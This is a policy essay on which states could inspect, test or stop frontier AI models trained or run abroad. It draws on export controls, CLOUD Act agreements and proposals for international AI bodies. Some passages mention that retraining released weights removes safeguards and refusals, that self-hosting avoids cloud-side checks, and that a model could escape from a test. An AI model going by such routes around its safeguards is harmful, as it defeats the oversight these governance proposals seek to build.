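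Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further. As Byrne describes them, they would remove foreign regulators' immunity, the ground on which 4chan lost, and let Americans sue regulators that target them. Depending on how broadly the final text defined censorship, a foreign safety regulator could be liable for damages in the United States just for sending a demand to an American developer.

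The American government argues that people in the United States should be free to publish whatever American law allows without foreign officials fining them for it. It also regards large European fines as a way to take money from successful American companies. The British government replies that a company that serves people in Britain should follow British rules there. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) points out that the act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. The European Commission likewise insists that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory.

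The British argument would be weaker for an AI safety rule that made a developer retrain its only model than for a rule that a company can obey in one country at a time, because retraining would change the model for every American user too. The American position is also hard to reconcile with the rule of November 2026, under which the US government decides whom a Singapore company may serve from Malaysia.

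If the developer's home country refuses to collect a fine, the regulator can still block the service. A threat of tariffs is harder to resist because tariffs would hurt farmers and carmakers who have nothing to do with AI. The regulator's own government may then press it to drop the case, even if the regulator has a strong legal claim and plenty of local assets to seize.

### The model still runs elsewhere

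Blocking a model can protect local users from it, but does much less to protect a country from people who use the model abroad. If South Korea blocked a model, Koreans would be safer from some harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but a criminal in another country could still use the model to attack a Korean hospital.

Released weights make this problem much worse. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the Italian order, under a licence that lets anyone copy and change them. Microsoft put R1 on its own cloud service the day before the order. So an Italian company could use the model without sending any data to DeepSeek. That would satisfy a privacy regulator worried about data going to China, but not a safety regulator worried about what the model could do.

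A developer cannot reliably recall weights even when it wants to. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already saved.

A state can still order hosting sites on its territory to remove the files and forbid local companies to run the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models in use, 15 of which rely on technology that big companies already sell. But they work mainly when the company running the model cooperates. The paper also finds that anyone who can retrain the weights can remove the safeguards built into them, although checks that a cloud company runs outside the model may survive. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can avoid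 those checks too.

### Switching off servers abroad

If court orders, payment restrictions and blocking access all fail, a government might consider having its own hackers disable the foreign servers. It would be using its power on another state's territory even if no officer crossed the border, and the *Lotus* judgment forbids that without permission.

States have argued about acting on computers in another country since at least 2000, when the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job offer. Agents recorded the hackers' passwords and used them to copy files from servers in Russia. An American judge admitted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Disabling a data centre would be a greater intrusion than copying files, and its other customers, perhaps including hospitals, could lose their services.

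Governments disagree about when such an operation is illegal. The African Union's member states said in 2024 that any unauthorised access to a computer system on a state's territory breaches its sovereignty. France takes a similarly strict view of attacks on its own systems. Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty does not by itself create a rule against cyber operations. In its view, the main limit is the ban on coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Shutting down a large data centre to change the host's AI policy could well be illegal on the British view too.

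International law excuses some acts that would otherwise be illegal. A state may take proportionate countermeasures if the host state has broken an obligation towards it. It may also plead necessity if acting is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. That plea might succeed if a model were attacking the country's power grid. It would be much harder to defend on the evidence available in June 2026, when the American government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a jailbreak was dangerous. No state appears to have openly disabled another country's AI model on either ground.

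Police have shut down criminal networks across borders by getting each country to act on its own territory. In January 2021, forces from eight countries jointly seized hundreds of servers belonging to Emotet, a network that spread malicious software, but it was back within ten months. Those governments all wanted Emotet gone, whereas a country that hosts a frontier model may be earning a good deal from the data centre and so be less willing to act.

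## Who could inspect or stop the model in four example cases?

A government would ask its lawyers which ordinary powers apply to the companies involved long before it considered hacking a foreign data centre. The answer varies widely across the four hypothetical cases below. In each, the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is above the EU, Korean and Californian thresholds.

### Four models

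An American developer trains the Gulf model on an American cloud company's servers in Abu Dhabi and sells access worldwide, including in the EU. This would be possible at the campus that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate there. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that the campus's first 200 megawatts are expected in 2026, but nobody appears to have announced a frontier model trained on it.

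A Chinese developer trains the open-weight model on Nvidia chips rented from a Malaysian operator, then publishes the weights for anyone to download. Such rentals are common, and Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) calls renting capacity abroad a crucial workaround for Chinese developers.

A French developer trains the French model in France, on servers that an American company runs, and sells access in Europe and elsewhere. In 2024, the French company Mistral agreed to use Microsoft's machines for training, though not necessarily ones in France.

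An American developer trains the internal model in Malaysia, on servers that a local operator installed in 2025. Only the developer's staff use it, for research that no customer depends on. OpenAI's plans at Narvik suggest that American developers may train abroad, but no company has publicly described reserving a frontier model trained abroad for internal use.

### What each state could do

The table rates a power as clear if a law already in force plainly covers both the demand and the company, and as contested if lawyers could reasonably dispute either point. Stopping a model means ending its use everywhere, which is much harder than withdrawing it from one market. The ratings concern only the law. The last column gives the problem most likely to hinder whoever uses the power.

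| Model | Question | Best available power, and whom it binds | Answer | Likeliest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | Records | EU request for documents, or an American subpoena; the developer | Clear power | Arguments over trade secrets |
| Gulf | Testing | EU evaluation; the developer | Clear power | Security conditions at the site may keep testers out |
| Gulf | Safeguards | EU request; the developer | Clear power | An evaluation has to come first |
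| Gulf | Stopping | American export-control letter; the developer | Contested power | Remote use may not be an export |
| Open-weight | Records | Demand from Chinese police or security agencies; the developer | Clear power | China may not share what it learns |
| Open-weight | Testing | EU evaluation; the developer | Clear power | The developer may have nothing in Europe to seize |
| Open-weight | Safeguards | EU request; the developer | Clear power | Users can remove the safeguards |
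| Open-weight | Stopping | None after publication | No power found | Copies exist in many countries |
| French | Records | EU request to the developer; American warrant to the operator | Clear power | French law may forbid the operator to obey the warrant |
| French | Testing | EU evaluation; the developer | Clear power | Too few qualified testers |
| French | Safeguards | EU request; the developer | Clear power | An evaluation has to come first |
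| French | Stopping | EU withdrawal combined with a French export restriction; the developer | Contested power | Remote use may not be an export |
| Internal | Records | Californian reporting duties, or an American subpoena; the developer | Clear power | California gets only summaries, and a subpoena needs a lawful inquiry |
| Internal | Testing | None | No power found | Nobody sells the model |
| Internal | Safeguards | Californian fine for breaking the developer's own safety framework; the developer | Clear power | The developer writes the framework |
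| Internal | Stopping | Malaysian emergency powers; the operator | Contested power | Malaysia would have to declare an emergency |

No state has a clear power to stop any of the four models everywhere. Governments are much better able to ask questions about the models than to stop them, and the EU holds most of the clear powers even though only one of the models was trained on its territory.

### The Gulf model

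The EU has a clearer right than the United States to test an American company's model in Abu Dhabi. American testing before release is voluntary, but the European Commission can appoint its own testers and fine a developer that refuses them access. The testers would not have to visit the UAE. If American security conditions barred foreigners from the machines there, the developer could copy the weights to a server in Europe, as long as the conditions allowed it. Nobody has published those conditions in full.

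The United States has a weaker claim to stop the model than its success against Anthropic in June 2026 might suggest. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an American law firm's summary of the November rule, says that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, has long treated sending software code out of the country as an export. Officials would therefore have an obvious transfer to control if a developer trained a model in California and sent the weights to Abu Dhabi, but that transfer may never happen if the developer trains the model in Abu Dhabi.

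Officials can no longer rely on the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights either, because the November rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster confirms. The developer would probably still obey a letter from American officials, but it would have a stronger case if it sued.

The UAE could cut the campus's electricity. According to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the planned campus could eventually use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, so the government will have to monitor its supply closely. But after Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE decided to replace it with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). Officials would then have to disconnect several sites to shut down the computing, and the developer could still serve customers from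 copies of the model in other countries.

American and European orders could also conflict. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June, the developer would need a licence to give any foreigner access, including the Commission's testers. British government testers lost access to Anthropic's models this way. Unlike them, the Commission has the power to insist on access and could threaten a fine. The developer would almost certainly obey the American order and tell the Commission that it had neither intentionally nor negligently refused the test.

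### The open-weight model

Testing the open-weight model is easier than the table suggests, because nobody needs legal authority to do it after publication. Any government with enough chips and skilled staff can download the weights and test the model. Its testers can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which they couldn't do through a customer account. This would show what a determined criminal could get out of it.

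The results would come too late to make the published version safer. The EU could ask the developer for better safeguards, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using the old version. The developer might also try to avoid the EU's rules through its licence. Tencent has published some of its models under terms that exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea, but such terms do little to stop Europeans from downloading the files.

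#### Before the weights are public

During training, a US rule restricts the rental, while Malaysian officers can enter the building. This division proved awkward in the dispute over Speedmatrix, a unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was asked about allegations that Chinese users had obtained Nvidia chips through Speedmatrix. He had no plans to investigate. If the company bought the chips for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

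Later that month the United States put Speedmatrix on its trade blacklist. Shortly afterwards, on 24 November, Speedmatrix's landlord, DayOne, began telling its lenders that it would cut ties. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne. DayOne is a Singapore company, so American officials could not simply order it to end the lease. But it hopes to sell shares in the United States, so it had good reason to keep them happy. The Malaysian trade ministry's instruction not to serve Megaspeed may also have influenced its decision.

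A landlord can act quickly enough to interrupt a large training run. If Speedmatrix filled its 18 megawatts with Nvidia B200s, at about 1.8 kilowatts each including the rest of the server, it would have room for roughly 10,000 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the calculation for a model of 10^26 operations would be:

10,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (9 × 10^18) ≈ 11 million seconds, or about 130 days

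The same run would take about five weeks on the 36,000 chips in ByteDance's Malaysian plan, which leaves much less time to discover it and end a lease.

The operator would have some legal arguments against the Americans. The November rule applies only to suppliers with "knowledge" that the chips will serve restricted customers on a large scale. For rentals that began before the rule, the operator could also cite BIS's own advisory opinions, which Wiley notes left cloud computing capacity outside the export regulations. The Americans would find it even harder to use the rule to stop a model because it was unsafe, since BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using remote computing to get round restrictions on American technology.

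Closing one cluster might also send the developer elsewhere. It could not easily buy its own machines outside China, because a policy in the Federal Register (2026) requires officials to presume that they should refuse licences to export the covered chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Renting has been more flexible. Before the November rule, Chinese companies were rushing to secure Nvidia capacity abroad, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The Beijing developer Moonshot mainly wanted machines to run its models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Reuters reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have since moved part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives.

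#### After publication

American influence over chips matters much less once a model's weights are public. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Alibaba's cloud service and Huawei's Ascend chips supported it almost immediately, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). So people could run it without an American chip or an American cloud account.

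China could probably have prevented publication, because the developer's executives live there and few would release a model after officials told them not to. The Chinese government is therefore the only one with real influence over both the developer and the decision to publish, although other countries may bear much of the harm if it decides badly.

### The internal model

No state appears to have the power to make the developer of the internal model submit to an outside safety test. The EU has the most detailed testing rules, but they do not cover a model that nobody in the Union can buy and that no product depends on. The data centre is in Malaysia, while the developer's staff and headquarters are in the United States, where the federal testing scheme is voluntary.

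The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, plans a bill for early 2027 that would bring stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk AI. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) adds that the bill would set up incident reporting and that the government is developing an AI safety institute to test for risks. The minister's examples included children who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. If the drafters concentrate on harm to users, they could easily leave out a research model that has no users in Malaysia.

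California has more authority over this model than the EU does. Its law on frontier models covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and requires the developer to follow its published safety framework. If the developer promises in that framework that no experimental model will have unsupervised internet access, and engineers give the Malaysian model such access, California can seek a fine. But the state cannot decide what the developer promises, and the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes and explains the change.

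The internal model would be difficult to stop for different reasons. An American export-control letter might bar the developer's foreign employees from using it, but Americans in San Francisco could still use it. Malaysia could close the data centre if it declared an emergency, but it would first have to learn of the danger. Only the developer's staff would have examined the model, and Californian law would not require them to tell Malaysia about any danger they found.

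The internal model is the clearest example of a model that no state has both the legal power and the practical means to control. The open-weight model cannot be recalled, but China had a chance to stop its release. No government can require a test of the internal model at any point, even though the United States could reach everyone whose cooperation a test would require. Congress could create that power with an ordinary statute, since an American developer has little basis for objecting to being covered by American law.

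### The French model

Conflicting orders are the greater danger for the French model, because France and the United States can each punish the same operator. Suppose the FBI suspects that the developer helped hackers attack an American hospital. A judge in Virginia issues a warrant for the weights, and agents serve it on the American cloud company. The company cannot refuse on the ground that the files are in France.

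EU law may let the operator comply, but the French blocking statute would require the Americans to use a treaty or another lawful channel. Since the French fines are small and American contempt fines could grow every day, the operator would probably hand over the files. The developer can avoid much of this conflict by managing its own encryption keys. The FBI then could not read the files without help from the developer or the French authorities.

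An order to close the developer's account would be harder to avoid. If the United States imposed sanctions on the developer, the operator's American parent would have to stop serving it. But a French court could order the local subsidiary to keep the machines running, much as French judges kept Fruehauf's trailer contract in force in 1965. The operator would then face conflicting demands from the two governments, with executives in the United States and a data centre in France.

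The conflict over the Gulf model is less severe because the American order would rest on a doubtful theory about exports, and the Commission could postpone its test for a few weeks while the two governments talked. A cloud account can't be partly closed, so the French developer could lose its training run while the case was in court, unless it had saved a recent copy with another company.

#### Could France stop it worldwide?

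France may be able to do more against its own developer than the table's "contested" entry suggests. The Commission could ask the company to withdraw the model from the EU market, but people in Brazil or Japan could still use it. France could then try to restrict supply to foreign customers under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items (those with both civil and military uses). Article 9 lets a member state, on grounds of public security, require a licence to export items that are not on the usual control list.

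Together the two measures would cover customers inside and outside the Union. No government appears to have tried this with an AI model, and a court would have to decide whether answering a question from Tokyo exports the software or only the answer. The regulation helps France a little because it treats making software available electronically to people abroad as an export, but a customer who can only send questions never receives the software. The Commerce Department faces the same difficulty.

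The French government would have an advantage over the other governments because the developer, its engineers and the data centre are all in France. If the company refused to stop, French officials could cut the power without an American cloud company's help. They would still need a French law allowing it, and they would have to act before the developer moved a copy of the model abroad.

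## Could states agree whose order comes first?

The operator of the French model could avoid its dilemma if France and the United States agreed beforehand whose order came first. Governments have done this for demands for customer data. The CLOUD Act, which lets American investigators demand data that companies store abroad, also allows the US government to sign agreements that let partner countries send their own demands directly to American companies. The first agreement, with Britain, took effect in October 2022. It is the closest precedent for a deal on AI safety orders, although a dispute over Apple's encryption has shown its limits.

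### How the US-British agreement works

Each agreement lifts, for one country, the American ban on giving the contents of a customer's emails directly to foreign police, as Salgado (2025) explains in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*. It does not itself oblige anyone to hand over data. A British order, for example, gets all its force from British law.

By March 2025 only Britain and Australia had an agreement with the United States. GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out the conditions in section 2523. The Attorney General must certify, with the Secretary of State's approval, that the partner's laws give robust protection to privacy and civil liberties. Relevant factors include fair trials, free expression and oversight of the agencies that will ask for data. No court can review the certification, but Congress has 180 days to block the agreement, and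 the Attorney General must review it every five years.

Suppose detectives in London suspect a Spaniard in Madrid of running a fraud from an American email account. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, an order for the account's data must concern an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years and identify a specific account, person or device. A designated British authority certifies that the order complies with the agreement and sends it directly to the company. The authority must normally notify Spain too. The company then sends the data to the authority without any American judge approving the order.

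Britain may not target American citizens or permanent residents anywhere in the world, American corporations, or anyone in the United States. It also may not target a Spaniard in order to learn about an American. American investigators face looser limits. They may not target people or companies located in Britain, but they may target a British citizen who lives in Paris.

If the company thinks the agreement does not cover an order, it complains to the British authority first and then, if necessary, to the American one. The American authority can declare that the agreement does not cover the order, which restores the ban in American law. So the investigating state's order normally comes first, but the other government can object. American prosecutors may also need British permission to use the data in a death penalty case, and British prosecutors may need American permission to use it in a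 case that raises free speech concerns.

The agreement would do little against most frontier developers. It covers computer data that a company stores or processes for a user, so British detectives could perhaps obtain weights that ByteDance kept with an American cloud company. But they could not use it to target OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American corporations.

#### Twenty thousand requests

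Britain has used the agreement far more than the United States has. By October 2024, Britain had sent 20,142 requests to American companies and the United States had sent 63 to British ones, according to the first official report on the agreement, which Salgado (2025) analyses in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement*. Only 37 of the British requests were production orders for stored data. Most of the rest were for wiretaps, which capture messages as people send them.

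British officials credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024. The report did not include how many requests produced anything useful. The agreement also did not reduce the load on the treaty process, since mutual legal assistance does not cover wiretaps and Britain kept sending treaty requests at the same rate.

An agreement on AI audits would probably be just as lopsided. Most leading Western developers are American, so the United States would have the most to disclose. It accepted a similar imbalance in its agreement with Britain, partly because that agreement frees American companies from having to choose between two countries' laws.

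### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for iCloud backups on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even if a court orders it to. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had ordered Apple to make the backups readable. The order was a technical capability notice, a secret demand that a company keep the ability to help investigators. It reportedly applied worldwide, and a later court filing supported this, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In response, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain but kept it elsewhere.

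American politicians from both parties objected. Defense One (2025) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs wrote to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, to ask how the order fitted with the data agreement. Gabbard ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the order to something China would do. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. Two months later, according to the timeline in Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had withdrawn the first order and issued a second covering only "British users".

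Apple's first legal challenge ended that October because circumstances had changed, and by August 2026 it had brought another. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Investigatory Powers Act does not let the government regulate the security features a company offers, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The government replies that it is only asking Apple to keep giving the police help that the company has provided for years.

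The data agreement did little to settle this dispute. American law forbids such an agreement from requiring companies to be able to decrypt data, but it does not stop a partner country from imposing that duty under its own law. The agreement's objection procedure did not help either, because it covers only orders issued under the agreement. Apple also could not explain the problem freely in the United States. In a September 2026 letter published by Ron Wyden's Senate office (2026), Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson complain that Britain let Apple brief the Attorney General and the Vice President but not Congress.

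If Britain did narrow its demand, political pressure was probably a bigger reason than any clause in the agreement. Salgado wants partners to promise not to enforce such laws against each other's companies. The British government would lose a good deal by making that promise. It argues that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety.

### Why safety orders are harder

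Many AI safety orders would be more like the Apple notice than a request for emails. A company can hand over a fraudster's inbox without changing its service for anyone else, but a developer that retrains its model may change it for everyone.

Safety supervision also lasts much longer, since a developer keeps updating a model after release, but that alone need not rule out an agreement. Wiretaps also run for some time, and the US-British agreement requires them to have a fixed period. Bank supervisors in different countries have shared continuous oversight of international banks since the 1970s.

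National security is a greater obstacle. A frontier model's weights have strategic value to the United States, unlike a Spanish fraudster's emails. Even a test report could be sensitive if it included details of how well the model attacks power grids. Britain and the United States already trust each other with a great deal of intelligence, so they might manage to share such reports. The United States and China almost certainly could not share them on the same terms.

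These differences suggest starting with tests and records. Two governments can use the same test result even if they disagree about what the developer should do next. Orders to change or stop a model would need a separate and probably much weaker promise, such as a duty to consult the other government first.

### What an agreement on AI audits would need

The partners would first have to agree which models to cover. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations triggers extra safety duties in the EU but falls below the Korean and Californian thresholds. The partners could keep a joint list of every model that crosses either side's threshold, without needing identical laws. They could add other models by name as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power.

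States would also have to choose a lead authority for each model. The host state is a poor candidate, because a developer can copy the weights to another country in under an hour. There are too many market states. The developer's home state has the best claim, since it can reach the executives and engineers, but it may be tempted to protect a valuable company. This problem has arisen under EU data protection law, which gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment. Critics have long accused the Irish regulator of being too slow with American technology companies. For the ByteDance model, the lead authority would be Chinese, and few European governments would rely on its assurances alone.

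#### Accepting another country's tests

Medicines regulators have shown that such an agreement can work. Under an agreement that took effect in 2017, the EU and the United States rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, so a plant in Ireland does not need two sets of inspectors. The United States first assessed each EU country's inspectors, which took until July 2019. Both sides can still send their own inspectors.

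An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. If Britain's AI Security Institute had tested whether a model could help make a pathogen, the European Commission could accept the result without repeating the test. The Commission would still decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable in Europe.

Regulators around the world relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. After two crashes killed 346 people, the European regulator carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI regulator that accepts foreign test results should therefore be able to see how the testers got them and repeat a test if it has doubts.

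That conflicts with the need to protect weights and trade secrets. The safest arrangement would keep the weights where they are and let only results cross the border. Partners could also copy a clause of the US-British agreement that forbids passing data to a third country without consent. But if only the lead authority's testers can examine the weights, nobody else can check their work. A reasonable compromise would admit a few cleared testers from the partner country and exempt them from export controls. Such an exemption could have let British testers keep working when the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

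#### Emergencies

No government would agree to wait for a lead authority while a model was helping someone attack its hospitals. The agreement would therefore need to define an emergency. The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, already defines one as a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety" of a person, according to the text published by PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. This would cover the hospital attack but might not cover a model that had escaped from a test and not yet harmed anyone, so an AI agreement would probably need broader wording.

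EU data protection law also lets a regulator that is not the lead act on its own territory for up to three months in an urgent case. Norway, which applies the same law, did this in July 2023 when it banned Meta from using Norwegians' behaviour to target advertising at them. That October, the board of European regulators told Ireland to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. An AI agreement could similarly let any partner suspend a model locally and give the home state a few days to decide whether to stop it everywhere.

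### Existing bodies and proposals

The international network of AI institutes does the technical work that such an agreement would depend on. It began in 2024 with members including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In an early joint exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. The network shares such findings but has no power to decide whose test counts.

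The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty, but it does not allocate authority among its members, so it would not settle which order a developer should follow if two of them gave conflicting ones. Members promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they will meet and exchange information. The convention covers public authorities directly and lets each member choose how to deal with private companies. It exempts national security and most research before release.

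*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify states instead of companies. It would check whether a country's AI regulation met minimum standards. Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' aviation regulators without inspecting every aircraft.

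This approach has the great advantage that international inspectors would not need to see anyone's weights. It would partly allocate authority by making each state responsible for AI development within its jurisdiction. But China and Malaysia both have jurisdiction over the ByteDance model, so the organisation would still need a rule for choosing between them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stronger version, modelled on nuclear controls. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules and eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would bar states without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. This scheme would shift more authority than the other three. Malaysia would have a powerful reason to regulate training, and the host state would have a much clearer role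 than it has today.

Belfield argues that the chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item on the main nuclear export list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But weights are much harder to control than uranium, because people can copy them over a cable. The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed this. Nuclear inspectors also depend on the host country's consent, and North Korea expelled them in 2002.

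### The talks of 2026

Governments discussed a global arrangement several times in the autumn of 2026. In September, 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the UN General Assembly, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

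The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would make it easier for one country to use another's tests. Developers are to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" allows a country to accept foreign standards, but the passage does not specify which authority leads when several are competent. The initial list of signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or Malaysia.

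Canada also wants a permanent body, which it calls a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that governments needed to set one up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulators and monitors risks but cannot give orders. If Canada copied it closely, the new board would mostly share knowledge and put pressure on governments that fall behind.

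Supporters of a global agreement have become more hopeful since the American midterm elections. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the EU has renewed its push for a pact because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly over concerns about AI and data centres. The Hugging Face attack gave governments an example of an AI incident that crossed borders. Developers also have a reason to cooperate, because one accepted test would cost them less than five separate ones.

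For now, the reasons to expect failure are stronger. Congress cannot make President Trump sign an international agreement, and he can veto a law that prepares for one. The United States will also chair the G7 in 2027, which makes that group a less promising place for Canada's plan. China has no obvious reason to let foreign testers examine its developers' models, and American officials have even less reason to let Chinese testers examine American ones.

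A small agreement on test results is much more likely than a global pact. Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU could begin without the United States, and American developers that want to sell in those markets might well cooperate. The United States could join later if its companies complained enough about repeated tests, much as it passed the CLOUD Act when companies faced conflicting laws. A Chinese model trained in Malaysia would remain outside the agreement unless its developer wanted customers in the participating markets.
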